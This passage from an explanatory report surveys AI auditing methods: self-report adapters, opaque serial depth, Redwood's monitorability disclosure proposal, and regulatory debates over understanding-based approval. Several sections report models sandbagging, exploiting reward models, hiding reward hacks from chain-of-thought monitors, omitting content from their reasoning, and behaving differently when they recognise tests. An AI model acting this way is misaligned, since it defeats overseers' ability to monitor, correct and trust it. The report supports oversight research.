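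The adapter also worked on some very different models. Nine had learned to answer harmful requests written in code while behaving normally otherwise. The adapter's reports revealed the loss of refusal at least once in seven of these models, but the reports never mentioned the code. Another model had 52 implanted behaviours, all intended to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. It disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never disclosed their shared aim of getting a high score.

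False reports are a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues attached the adapter to the original Llama model, it often described behaviours from the adapter's training examples that it didn't have. They also tested two models trained to hide their abilities (sandbagging). With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' responses mentioned some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from comparable models that didn't sandbag. At these rates, if 10% of the models under audit were sandbagging, one response that mentioned it would raise the probability that the model was sandbagging from 10% to only about 19%. The reports also didn't identify the specific circumstances in which the two models hid their abilities.

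The adapter is best at finding behaviours added after the adapter was trained. In a smaller experiment, it described two such behaviours in 22% and 26% of responses. When the same behaviours were already present in the model used to train the adapter, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. This limits its use for developers who want to audit an original model rather than later versions of it. Preparing an adapter also takes substantial resources, because it requires a large collection of models with known behaviours, but using it afterwards takes few.

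Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly draws out information that the model already has, since even a very small adapter at one layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a full one in Qwen3 14B. They don't claim that it produces introspection in the strict sense. But success rates also depend on the adapter. In tests with the same model, training the adapter on more kinds of behaviour raised the share of correct descriptions on AuditBench from 1.9% to 10.0%, with no change to the models under audit. People who want to hide a behaviour can also defeat such reports, so a model may have a hidden behaviour even if it doesn't report one.

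## Opaque serial depth as a score for hidden computation

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text could show how a model reached its answer without relying on self-reports about internal states, but it helps an overseer only if the model does the important work there. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on hard tasks a transformer has to do some of this work in its chain of thought.

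The argument depends on the fact that information in a transformer can't go back from a late layer to an early one within a single pass. To build further on a late result, the model has to write a token and read it back in at the first layer. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text.

Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) made this argument quantitative in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable intermediate step. This depth depends on the model's design, so a developer can calculate it before training starts.

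### Counting hidden steps

In a simplified count where each layer is one step, a 60-layer model that writes a word after every pass has about 60 hidden steps between words, however long its answer is. If the model instead passes an unreadable internal state through all its layers 20 times before writing anything, it has about 1,200 hidden steps.

Real layers differ in how much work they do, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count smaller operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain of dependent operations counts. Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because the first adds four pairs, the second adds the two pairs of results, and the third adds the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

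A network of such operations is called a circuit in complexity theory, which is a different meaning from the circuits of earlier sections. The full definition is:

opaque serial depth = longest chain of operations between readable points, in the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs

The definition limits the circuit's size because otherwise a table of answers to every possible input could make almost any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one circuit that works and count its steps, which gives an upper limit on the true depth.

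### The depth of real models

They did this for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating only the input and output tokens as readable. They also wrote free software that automates the count.

| Model | Layers | Depth by hand | Depth by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

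The hand counts give 173 to 188 steps per layer, so for these models the score is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Longer texts hardly affect it, since doubling the length adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's depth. The software overestimates the depth by about 28% because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit, but it takes seconds instead of hours.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also ran the software on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each token. Its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. But the model had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48, which by itself would account for roughly two thirds of the difference, and they measured it on much shorter texts.

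Larger differences come from designs that let unreadable information return to earlier layers:

| Design | Longest hidden computation |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | One pass |
| Looped transformer, which repeats its layers k times per token | k passes |
| Model that feeds back its internal state for n steps | n passes |
| Model with an unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No fixed limit |

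Writing a token after every pass doesn't guarantee a low depth. In one version of the looped transformer, the loops share stored activity, so a hidden computation can continue from token to token without appearing in the text.

### Disagreement over what is readable

The score depends heavily on which steps count as readable. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated it for a model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 steps. If the drafts are readable, the model's depth is 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they aren't, its depth is roughly 48 times as large. In typical use the model stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces the larger figure to about a third.

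To decide, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or asking whether training mainly pushed the step to resemble human text.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, develops the second idea into a stricter rule. Under this rule, a step is readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added outputs that lack such a meaning, or trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. DiffusionGemma fails this rule because it passes on unreadable numbers as well as its drafts.

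The two teams also disagree about models that feed back a weighted mixture of several possible tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the mixtures readable because they still consist of ordinary tokens, while Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model's original training didn't include them. For a model that reasons in 1,000 of these steps, the depth is one pass if the mixtures count as readable and 1,000 passes if they don't.

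Even when the teams agree on what is readable, they can get different numbers. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculated a depth of 1,954, less than half the original 4,490. They allow more work in each operation and run some operations in parallel that the first count put in sequence. For a standard transformer, their count is roughly:

depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

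Width is the length of the list of numbers the model keeps for each token, and both logarithms are rounded up. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17), or 1,976. Doubling the width would add only four steps per layer. If developers keep scaling standard transformers at the historical rate, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years. A sudden large increase in depth would therefore suggest a change of design.

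The count can also include steps that hide nothing of interest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds 12,200 steps to its longest chain. These operations have no learned parameters, so they can't hold a plan. Leaving them out shortens the longest chain by 25%. Sheffield and colleagues call counting them a flaw in their definition.

### Redwood's reporting proposal

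Outsiders can't calculate the depth of most leading models because the companies keep the designs secret. In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* set out what companies should disclose. It covers a company's internal general-purpose models if they are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes research prototypes, partly because a company can abandon a design more easily at an early stage. Specialised image generators are exempt.

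Companies would publish the rough spread of depths across these models, including the deepest model in significant use, and explain their calculations. They would also share evidence on how well monitors can follow the models' reasoning. In one suggested test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and testers measure how often it completes the side task without a monitor catching it. The testers start with a simple prompt and then train the model to evade the monitor.

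Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, for example every six months. Each company would also publish a policy covering which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that such a design is safe to monitor, and how it weighs performance against monitoring.

Redwood suggests several protections for trade secrets. The experts could leave confidential details out of their public reports. Interviews with employees and a channel for whistleblowers might be enough to verify the depth figures without seeing a model's design. A company could also report its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's. If the open model had a depth of 10,000 and the company's model 25,000, the company would publish only "2.5". Redwood accepts that companies would still have to reveal some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest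 justifies it.

Expressing the score as a multiple of the open model's also makes it harder to game. A company could lower its raw figure by finding a shallower circuit for the same model, but Redwood would require it to apply the same shortcuts to the open model. Verifying the score by interview is weaker, because an expert who hasn't seen the design can't repeat the calculation.

OpenAI has already made an informal statement of this kind. Sheffield and colleagues quote its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's design, so outsiders can't convert this into a number. Redwood's proposal would instead use a reference model that anyone can examine.

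### Similar depth, more hidden ability

Depth limits how many hidden steps a model can take, but training determines how it uses them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The problems that earlier models in the test solved would take at most about 6 minutes.

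That is nearly a sevenfold increase in a model that OpenAI says is less than twice as deep as GPT-4. The cause isn't public. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even so, no one could have predicted the change in ability from the change in depth alone. Redwood suggests measuring how well a model performs without written reasoning, either alongside depth or instead of it. That requires a trained model, though, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring the ability out.

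Opaque serial depth also doesn't attribute behaviour to components. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 whether it names a capital city or refuses a request, and the number doesn't identify a head, neuron or feature responsible for either. Two models of equal depth could differ greatly in how well researchers can interpret their activity. Of the requirements for a usable score, depth best meets repeatability, provided everyone uses the same counting rules. It is less valid as a measure of introspectability, because it puts an upper bound on what could stay hidden but doesn't measure how much of a model's behaviour an examiner can explain.

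### What written reasoning can leave out

A low depth doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning gives the real cause of an answer. The argument for reading the written reasoning applies only to tasks that need many steps in sequence, and a model can act on a bad reason in very few steps. For example, it can use a single pass to copy its answer from a hint in the prompt, then write a plausible derivation that never mentions the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes the general point.

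Readable steps can also leave the reasoning between them unexplained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model whose first draft says "The answer is 8" and whose next says "The answer is 7". A reader can see that the answer changed, but not why. A model's choice of words could also carry hidden information. To check for this, researchers can paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model still performs as well. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although rewording can also lower performance when nothing is hidden.

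When AISI told models to omit particular content from their reasoning, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models do this without being told to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

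Training can make written reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that penalised shortcuts discussed openly in the reasoning. A shortcut here means reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

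| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have made the problem appear to shrink while it was growing. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though the evidence is one small run and one comparison.

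Opaque serial depth can't detect this kind of change. Training changed the model's weights but not its design, so its depth stayed the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this property because it lets a company calculate depth before training. They therefore recommend reporting depth alongside direct tests of whether monitors can follow a model's reasoning.

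## Proposals to make understanding a condition of release

Redwood proposes that companies report a model's opaque serial depth, but a high figure wouldn't stop them from releasing the model. Other proposals would make the case for release depend partly on evidence about a model's internals, or about how well its developers understand it. Critics reply that regulators should approve particular uses of a model, and that outside checks and monitoring matter more than an account of how it works.

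### Assessing the developer's understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed assessing developers as well as their models. A developer would have to explain what sort of model its training produced and why. Assessors would then judge whether the explanation justified the developer's confidence that the model was safe.

Hubinger's main concern was a model that tries to deceive its testers. Checking for deception could be harder than preventing it, because a tester who sees only the model's answers has to outwit a capable model, while a developer who prevents deception during training may not have to. He also feared that once a behavioural test became the accepted standard for safety, companies would have little reason to do anything more about deception.

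He would still keep behavioural tests. His follow-up, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), separates tests of capability, which check whether a model could do something if it tried, from tests of alignment, which check whether it would try. The table shows the assumptions behind each kind of test.

| Kind of test | What testers have to assume | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Question the model without further training | The model isn't gaming the test | Capability or alignment |
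| Train it on the task by trial and error, then test it | The model isn't withholding good attempts so that training can't reward them | Capability |
| Train it on examples of the task, then test it | The model isn't manipulating how training changes it | Capability |
| Assess the developer's understanding | "???" | Alignment |

To find out whether a model can answer questions about biological weapons, testers can train it on half of the questions and test it on the rest. Training pushes the model towards the right answers, so it would struggle to hide its ability. There is no similar pressure on a model that only pretends to be well behaved, because the pretence already scores well. Hubinger therefore wanted a different test for alignment, but he could not say what an assessor would have to assume for an understanding-based test to be reliable, which is why he left question marks in the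 table.

### How would a developer prove it?

Hubinger wanted a standard that didn't tie developers to one method, partly because methods change quickly. Developers could meet it through mechanistic interpretability, for example, or with a convincing account of why a training process produces safe models. The standard would have to require enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and require more as models became more capable.

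He conceded that it was very unclear what would prove understanding, or whether anyone had ever understood a model well enough for their work to serve as an example. He found all the existing tests he considered inadequate. In an auditing game, investigators search models for problems that other people have planted. This tests the investigators' tools, not anyone's understanding of the particular model a company wants to release. Predicting a model's behaviour on new tasks seems closer to the goal, but a developer could make good predictions by training a similar model and watching what it did, without understanding either one.

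Testers also can't check predictions in the cases that matter most. The researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a model that behaves well until someone shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The model can verify the factors with a single multiplication, but testers don't know them, so they can't create the situation in which the model would misbehave.

In the comments on his post, Hubinger suggested asking developers to fix a failure only by removing training data. Adding examples of good behaviour can correct a failure even if nobody knows its cause, but removing data works only if the developer knows which examples taught the model to fail. He accepted that retraining a large model would cost too much, so someone would have to find an approximation. He also suggested asking developers to explain each failure after it happened. This would be a demanding test,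 but it depends on the failures being small enough to recover from.

### Causal scrubbing and rare failures

Another candidate was causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing an explanation of a model's behaviour. An analyst states which parts of the model produce the behaviour and what information each part uses. Software then replaces the activity in every supposedly irrelevant part with activity from unrelated prompts. In the relevant parts, it swaps in activity from prompts that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if an attention head only detects that a name has appeared twice, activity from another sentence with a repeated name in the same position should work just as well. The explanation passes if the model's performance barely changes.

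Hubinger objected that a useless explanation can also pass causal scrubbing. If an analyst claimed that the whole model matters for every behaviour, the software would have nothing to replace, and performance couldn't fall. The test can show that the named parts are sufficient for a behaviour, but not that all of them are necessary.

A commenter replied that Redwood was working on this problem by training software to find explanations and penalising those that used more dimensions of the residual stream. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so an explanation that used all 768 would score worse than one that preserved the behaviour equally well with 50. An adversary would also try to change the predictions by restoring parts that the explanation had left out. If it could change them much, the explanation would fail.

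Hubinger also wanted guarantees about the worst case rather than the average. If a model behaves dangerously on one prompt in a million, an explanation that misses this behaviour can still be right about 99.9999% of prompts, so the omission would barely lower its average score. Causal scrubbing needs a set of prompts to average over, and Hubinger thought using all the training data would help a lot but might not be enough. Redwood's adversary doesn't solve this either, because it searches for missing parts of the model, not rare prompts.

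### The audit gap

Three years later, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) applied a similar argument to AI laws and guidelines. It argues that these rules increasingly call for assurances that behavioural tests can't support, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

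How much a clean test record lowers the chance of a hidden objective depends on how well the model would conceal one. Suppose an assessor initially puts that chance at 10%. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it during testing nine times out of ten, a clean record lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model would recognise every test and behave perfectly, the chance stays at 10%.

Seth and Sankarapu, of Lexsi Labs, accept behavioural tests for many purposes, such as showing that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within set limits. They object to using these tests to claim that something dangerous is absent, especially when a model might have reason to hide it.

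They define the audit gap as the difference between the access to a model that a rule's evidence requires and the access that outside verifiers can get. They rank access on a five-level scale. At the first level, a verifier sees only the model's answers. The second adds documents about the model, and the third, "grey-box" access, adds some internal information, such as activity or gradients. The fourth, "white-box" access, covers the weights, training data and training process. At the fifth, a government body examines the system under its legal powers.

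The colour ratings show how far outsiders can check a rule's claims. Green means they can do so routinely, amber means they can do so partly or under special agreements, and red means they lack the necessary access at scale.

| Law or guideline | Evidence it accepts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Documents and some internal information | Red |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general-purpose models | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
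| California's SB 53 | Behaviour and documents | Red |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behaviour | Green and amber |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| India's AI Governance Guidelines | Behaviour and documents | Amber |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Behaviour | Amber |

The full comparison covers 21 instruments, including voluntary company frameworks and a California bill that the governor vetoed. None is fully green. Singapore's does best because it mostly covers properties that a test can measure, such as bias and robustness.

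Article 14 of the EU's rules for high-risk systems says that human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no threshold and names no method. A provider might satisfy this wording with a picture of which words the model attended to, without showing how the model reached its answer.

The ratings are less rigorous than the definition suggests. By that definition, SB 53 should have a small gap, because it accepts behavioural evidence and documents, which outsiders can often examine. Seth and Sankarapu rate it red because they think this evidence can't support the claims they read into the law, though they acknowledge that a developer can comply without proving those claims. The gap they rate is therefore partly the difference between the assurance people might expect from the law and what it requires.

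They also checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They based their judgement of what verifiers can access on agreements from 2024 and 2025, so it may be out of date wherever developers have since allowed more access.

### A pilot that uses internal evidence

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws state what behavioural tests can and can't establish, and that outside evaluators add evidence from the model's internals to the voluntary tests they already run before a model's release. They don't want governments to require mechanistic interpretability yet.

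Their pilot starts with a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, the developer supplies evidence of three kinds:

| Evidence | What it should show | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The model's activity reveals whether a prompt calls for a refusal | AUROC of 0.95 |
| Activation patching | Disrupting particular components makes refusals much less common | A fall of 1.5 standard deviations |
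| Comparison before and after safety training | The probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training | Any positive difference |

An independent body sets the minimums before the evaluation, so that developers and verifiers can't agree on easier ones. The verifier then repeats the analysis in a secure enclave, which is protected hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights. The verifier has a fixed computing budget, such as one day on an H100 chip, and must publish the result even if the evidence doesn't hold up.

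A single kind of evidence can easily mislead. The best probe in the clinical triage study would have met the minimum for probes, but most of the corrections failed, which would have given a verifier reason not to rely on the probe alone. Asking for several kinds of evidence is therefore reasonable, but all three kinds could still mislead together.

Seth and Sankarapu address the objection that their proposal would replace weak behavioural assurance with equally weak mechanistic assurance. They accept the risk, and add that a developer could train a model to give clean probe results without making it safer. If the pilot can't produce reproducible evidence, they think governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. They also warn that a map of the components behind refusal would help someone who wanted to disable it.

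A larger problem is that the pilot doesn't test the kind of claim that motivated it. A model's refusals of requests about weapons are visible, and behavioural tests already measure them fairly well. The pilot excludes claims that a verifier can't decide using a set of test cases. That seems to rule out a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives, so the pilot could succeed completely without settling whether a model has any.

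Some evidence suggests internal methods can help detect hidden behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu cite Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. These are strong results, but even a 1% false-alarm rate matters when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

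They also cite a blind auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. Because the teams differed in data access as well as tools, the game doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

Model size also limits the pilot. In May 2026, Seth and Sankarapu judged that verifiers could already run probes and small patching experiments in secure enclaves on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but could not yet run full patching on models with more than 405 billion. For 2028, they are aiming for a 72-hour audit that produces a certificate a developer could include in a submission under the EU AI Act.

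*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) points to private auditors, certifiers, insurers and buyers, who, like governments, could ask for causal evidence about how a model works. A buyer could do this without waiting for a new law, though the same doubts about the evidence would apply.

### Eight requirements for an audit

Even good evidence about a model's components may be useless to the people who have to act on it. A doctor can't judge a model's diagnosis from a list of attention heads, and an interpretability researcher may not know which diagnoses are dangerous. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* sets eight requirements for an audit that would connect the two kinds of expertise.

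The requirements cover each stage of an audit. Domain experts define the safety properties that matter, such as never recommending a fatal combination of drugs. Technical auditors find the relevant circuits and validate them. They then explain them in the experts' terms and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If someone corrects the model, the auditors check that the correction lasts and look for side effects.

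According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully, with measured coverage, into concepts that domain experts use. The paper treats these as the field's central open problems.

Other research supports this diagnosis. Software can already find circuits automatically, but Mahale's results often conflicted, even on a model as small as GPT-2 small. Translation can go wrong even when the circuit is right. For example, a "sports" concept can also carry information about gender, and a coverage figure wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake.

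The remaining six requirements aren't easy to meet either. Raj's steering experiments, for example, showed how hard it is to check for side effects.

*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) sets out a research programme with a similar aim. Its eight research questions range from forming a hypothesis about a model to verifying a correction and keeping the system robust over time. In the main example, a doctor asks why a medical model recommended against surgery for a 72-year-old patient.

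An auditor might find a neuron that is active for this patient and conclude that it detects age, when it actually detects risk factors. Switching it off to correct a bias about age would remove legitimate medical reasoning. To tell which one the neuron detects, the auditor can test the model on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few. If the neuron responds only to the young patient, it probably tracks risk. Barez wants software agents to design and run tests like this.

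Barez also proposes a practical score for explanations. Researchers would show experts a set of predictions with known errors, then count how many errors the experts caught with the explanation and how many correct predictions they wrongly rejected. For example, an explanation that helped doctors catch 80 errors out of 100 instead of 50 would be valuable, unless it also made them reject many sound diagnoses. Unlike a coverage score, this measures whether the explanation is useful to the person making the decision. It wouldn't show whether the explanation was complete, and experts can catch only the errors they can recognise.

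The programme goes further than an audit because each expert's correction would permanently change the model. Barez argues that if an intervention fixes the problem, the auditor must have located it correctly. That doesn't follow. COAR's edits also succeeded, but they didn't show where a behaviour was stored. Permanent corrections would also complicate approval, because the model in use would soon differ from the one assessors had approved.

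### Approving a use instead of a model

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, reject the idea that regulators should wait for an explanation of a model's internals before allowing its use. They accept that such explanations can be valuable evidence, but consider it a fallacy to make them the deciding condition.

Konrad and colleagues want regulators to approve specific uses of a model, partly because its ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex management task, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than those who didn't. Approving or banning the model as a whole would be wrong for some of these tasks.

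Konrad and colleagues also compare AI with human experts, and want similar safeguards for each use of a model. Hospitals and regulators let a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain works. They rely on her training and exams, watch her results and can withdraw her licence, and patients can sue if she is negligent. Under the proposal, a company that builds a medical service on a freely available model would be responsible for that service, even though it didn't develop the model.

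They cite the 53-point gap in the clinical triage study as evidence that understanding a model isn't enough to control it, but the study's failed corrections are better evidence.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues propose that developers report six properties of each use of a model alongside its capability scores. They call the result Verification Coverage. The table applies it to an invented hospital that uses a model to sort incoming messages from patients.

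| Component | What assessors look for | The hospital's evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Most real use falls within the approved purpose | 97% of logged messages are from adult patients, as approved | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Someone can check the outputs | Nurses compare a sample with the final diagnoses | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | The operator would detect failures and changes after release | No plan | 0 |
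| Accountability clarity | A named person or organisation is responsible | The hospital's medical director | 1 |
| Contestability | Affected people can get reasons and appeal | Patients can ask for a review within five days | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Set triggers lead to restriction or withdrawal | Written limits and a named decision-maker | 1 |

Each component scores 1 if it is present and sufficiently documented, and 0 otherwise. The weakest one decides the result:

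Verification Coverage = lowest of the six scores

The hospital scores 0, so it can't get approval. An equal-weighted average would be 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, which is high enough to hide the fact that nobody would notice if the model got worse. Better evidence on the other five components can't make up for the lack of monitoring, so the hospital has to set it up and apply again. A score of 1 would allow regulators to consider the use, but they could still refuse it.

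Konrad and colleagues let assessors publish a weighted average if they also publish the six separate scores. This resembles the approach of Ferrara, who reports a profile of introspective abilities instead of one number. The weakest-part rule adds a decision to the profile, which is more useful to a regulator, but that decision depends heavily on where assessors put the line between 0 and 1, as when someone decided that the hospital's 97% was enough to pass.

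Konrad and colleagues used high, medium and low instead of 0 and 1 to rate existing arrangements in five fields:

| Field | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
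| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

Each of the five fields has at least one low rating. If "low" counted as 0, these arrangements would not be enough for approval in any of them, and operators would have to add their own safeguards. A rule meant as an alternative to waiting for interpretability could therefore also block many uses, at least at first.

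The rule proposed by Konrad and colleagues might have a large effect in medicine. A 2024 review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US found that the documents for only 62 (9%) contained a prospective study for monitoring the device after release. Some of the other devices may have been monitored in other ways, but Konrad and colleagues say such a deficiency would block approval under their rule.

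None of the six components measures how well anyone understands the model. A completely opaque model can get the maximum score if people can check its outputs and withdraw it when it fails. Verification Coverage is therefore not a score for introspectability, and Konrad and colleagues don't present it as one. They treat evidence about a model's internals as one possible input, alongside behavioural tests, independent reviews and the views of affected people.

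### Models that recognise tests

The two sides disagree most clearly about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Konrad and colleagues accept that models do this. They cite a 2025 benchmark by Needham and colleagues, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. They also cite evidence that models can deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

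Their answer is to use many kinds of check. Independent experts would evaluate each use, keep some tests secret, and report disagreements instead of averaging them away. The operator would monitor the model after release, and regulators could withdraw approval if problems appeared. A model that behaves well only in tests might pass at first, but monitoring would reveal how it behaves in real work.

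Monitoring a model after release works best for failures that are frequent and reversible. If a credit model starts rejecting good applicants, monitoring can reveal the pattern and the lender can reconsider the applications. It works much less well for a model that waits for a rare opportunity to do something irreversible, the case that worries Hubinger. Monitoring would show nothing unusual until the model acted, and withdrawing approval afterwards might be too late.

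The comparison with surgeons is also weaker here because one dangerous surgeon doesn't make the others dangerous, whereas a thousand hospitals might use the same model, and a hidden objective in it would be present in all of them. Approving each hospital's use separately wouldn't make those risks independent. Seth and Sankarapu make the related argument that advanced AI doesn't yet have limits comparable to those in aviation and medical devices, where physics or chemistry restricts what can go wrong and engineers know more about the likely failures.

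Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. But they deny that such evidence should be required for every use. A hospital might reasonably approve a narrow tool for reading scans if doctors can check its results, even if nobody can explain the model.

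Supporters of understanding-based tests face a similar challenge, because internal evidence can also be wrong. For example, a circuit trace that shows no deception is only weak evidence that there is none. A developer under pressure to pass might choose the most reassuring analysis, or train the model to look reassuring when analysed. Hubinger demands worst-case guarantees in response to this kind of problem, but no current method provides them.

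The practical difference may be smaller than it looks, because under the weakest-part rule a use with no adequate verifier can't get approval. If internal evidence is the only way to rule out a dangerous objective, and that evidence isn't yet good enough, Konrad and colleagues' rule would block any use that depends on ruling it out. They say much the same about fields where no adequate check exists, in which a model could still advise a named person who remained responsible but couldn't make important decisions alone. The remaining dispute is over which uses carry enough risk of hidden objectives to need internal evidence, and none of these proposals gives a way to decide that.

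### The readiness-level certificate

An unsigned and undated proposal would legally require the riskiest AI systems to have an "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate before developers could offer them to UK users. Parliament would pass a short law to create the scheme, and regulations would set out the details. The threshold would follow the EU's definition of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the scheme would require additional evidence for systems that act on their own initiative, modify themselves or create other agents.

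To get the certificate, developers would have to demonstrate causal control over the components that matter for serious risks. Testers would look for deception and deliberate underperformance, and check how the model behaved in unfamiliar conditions. To make gaming harder, they would keep some tests secret, change them regularly, and examine the model's parameters in a secure enclave. If the evidence was incomplete or easy to game, the developer would have to offer a less capable system or block UK users. Regulators could order app stores and payment companies to stop supporting an uncertified service and, as a last resort, order internet providers to block it.

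Despite its name, the UK proposal defines no levels, only a pass or a refusal. NASA's similarly named technology readiness levels run from 1 to 9, each with a description that an engineer can compare with a project. The UK proposal doesn't specify how much causal control would be enough or how assessors should measure it, so two assessors could agree on every experimental result for a model and still disagree about whether to issue the certificate.
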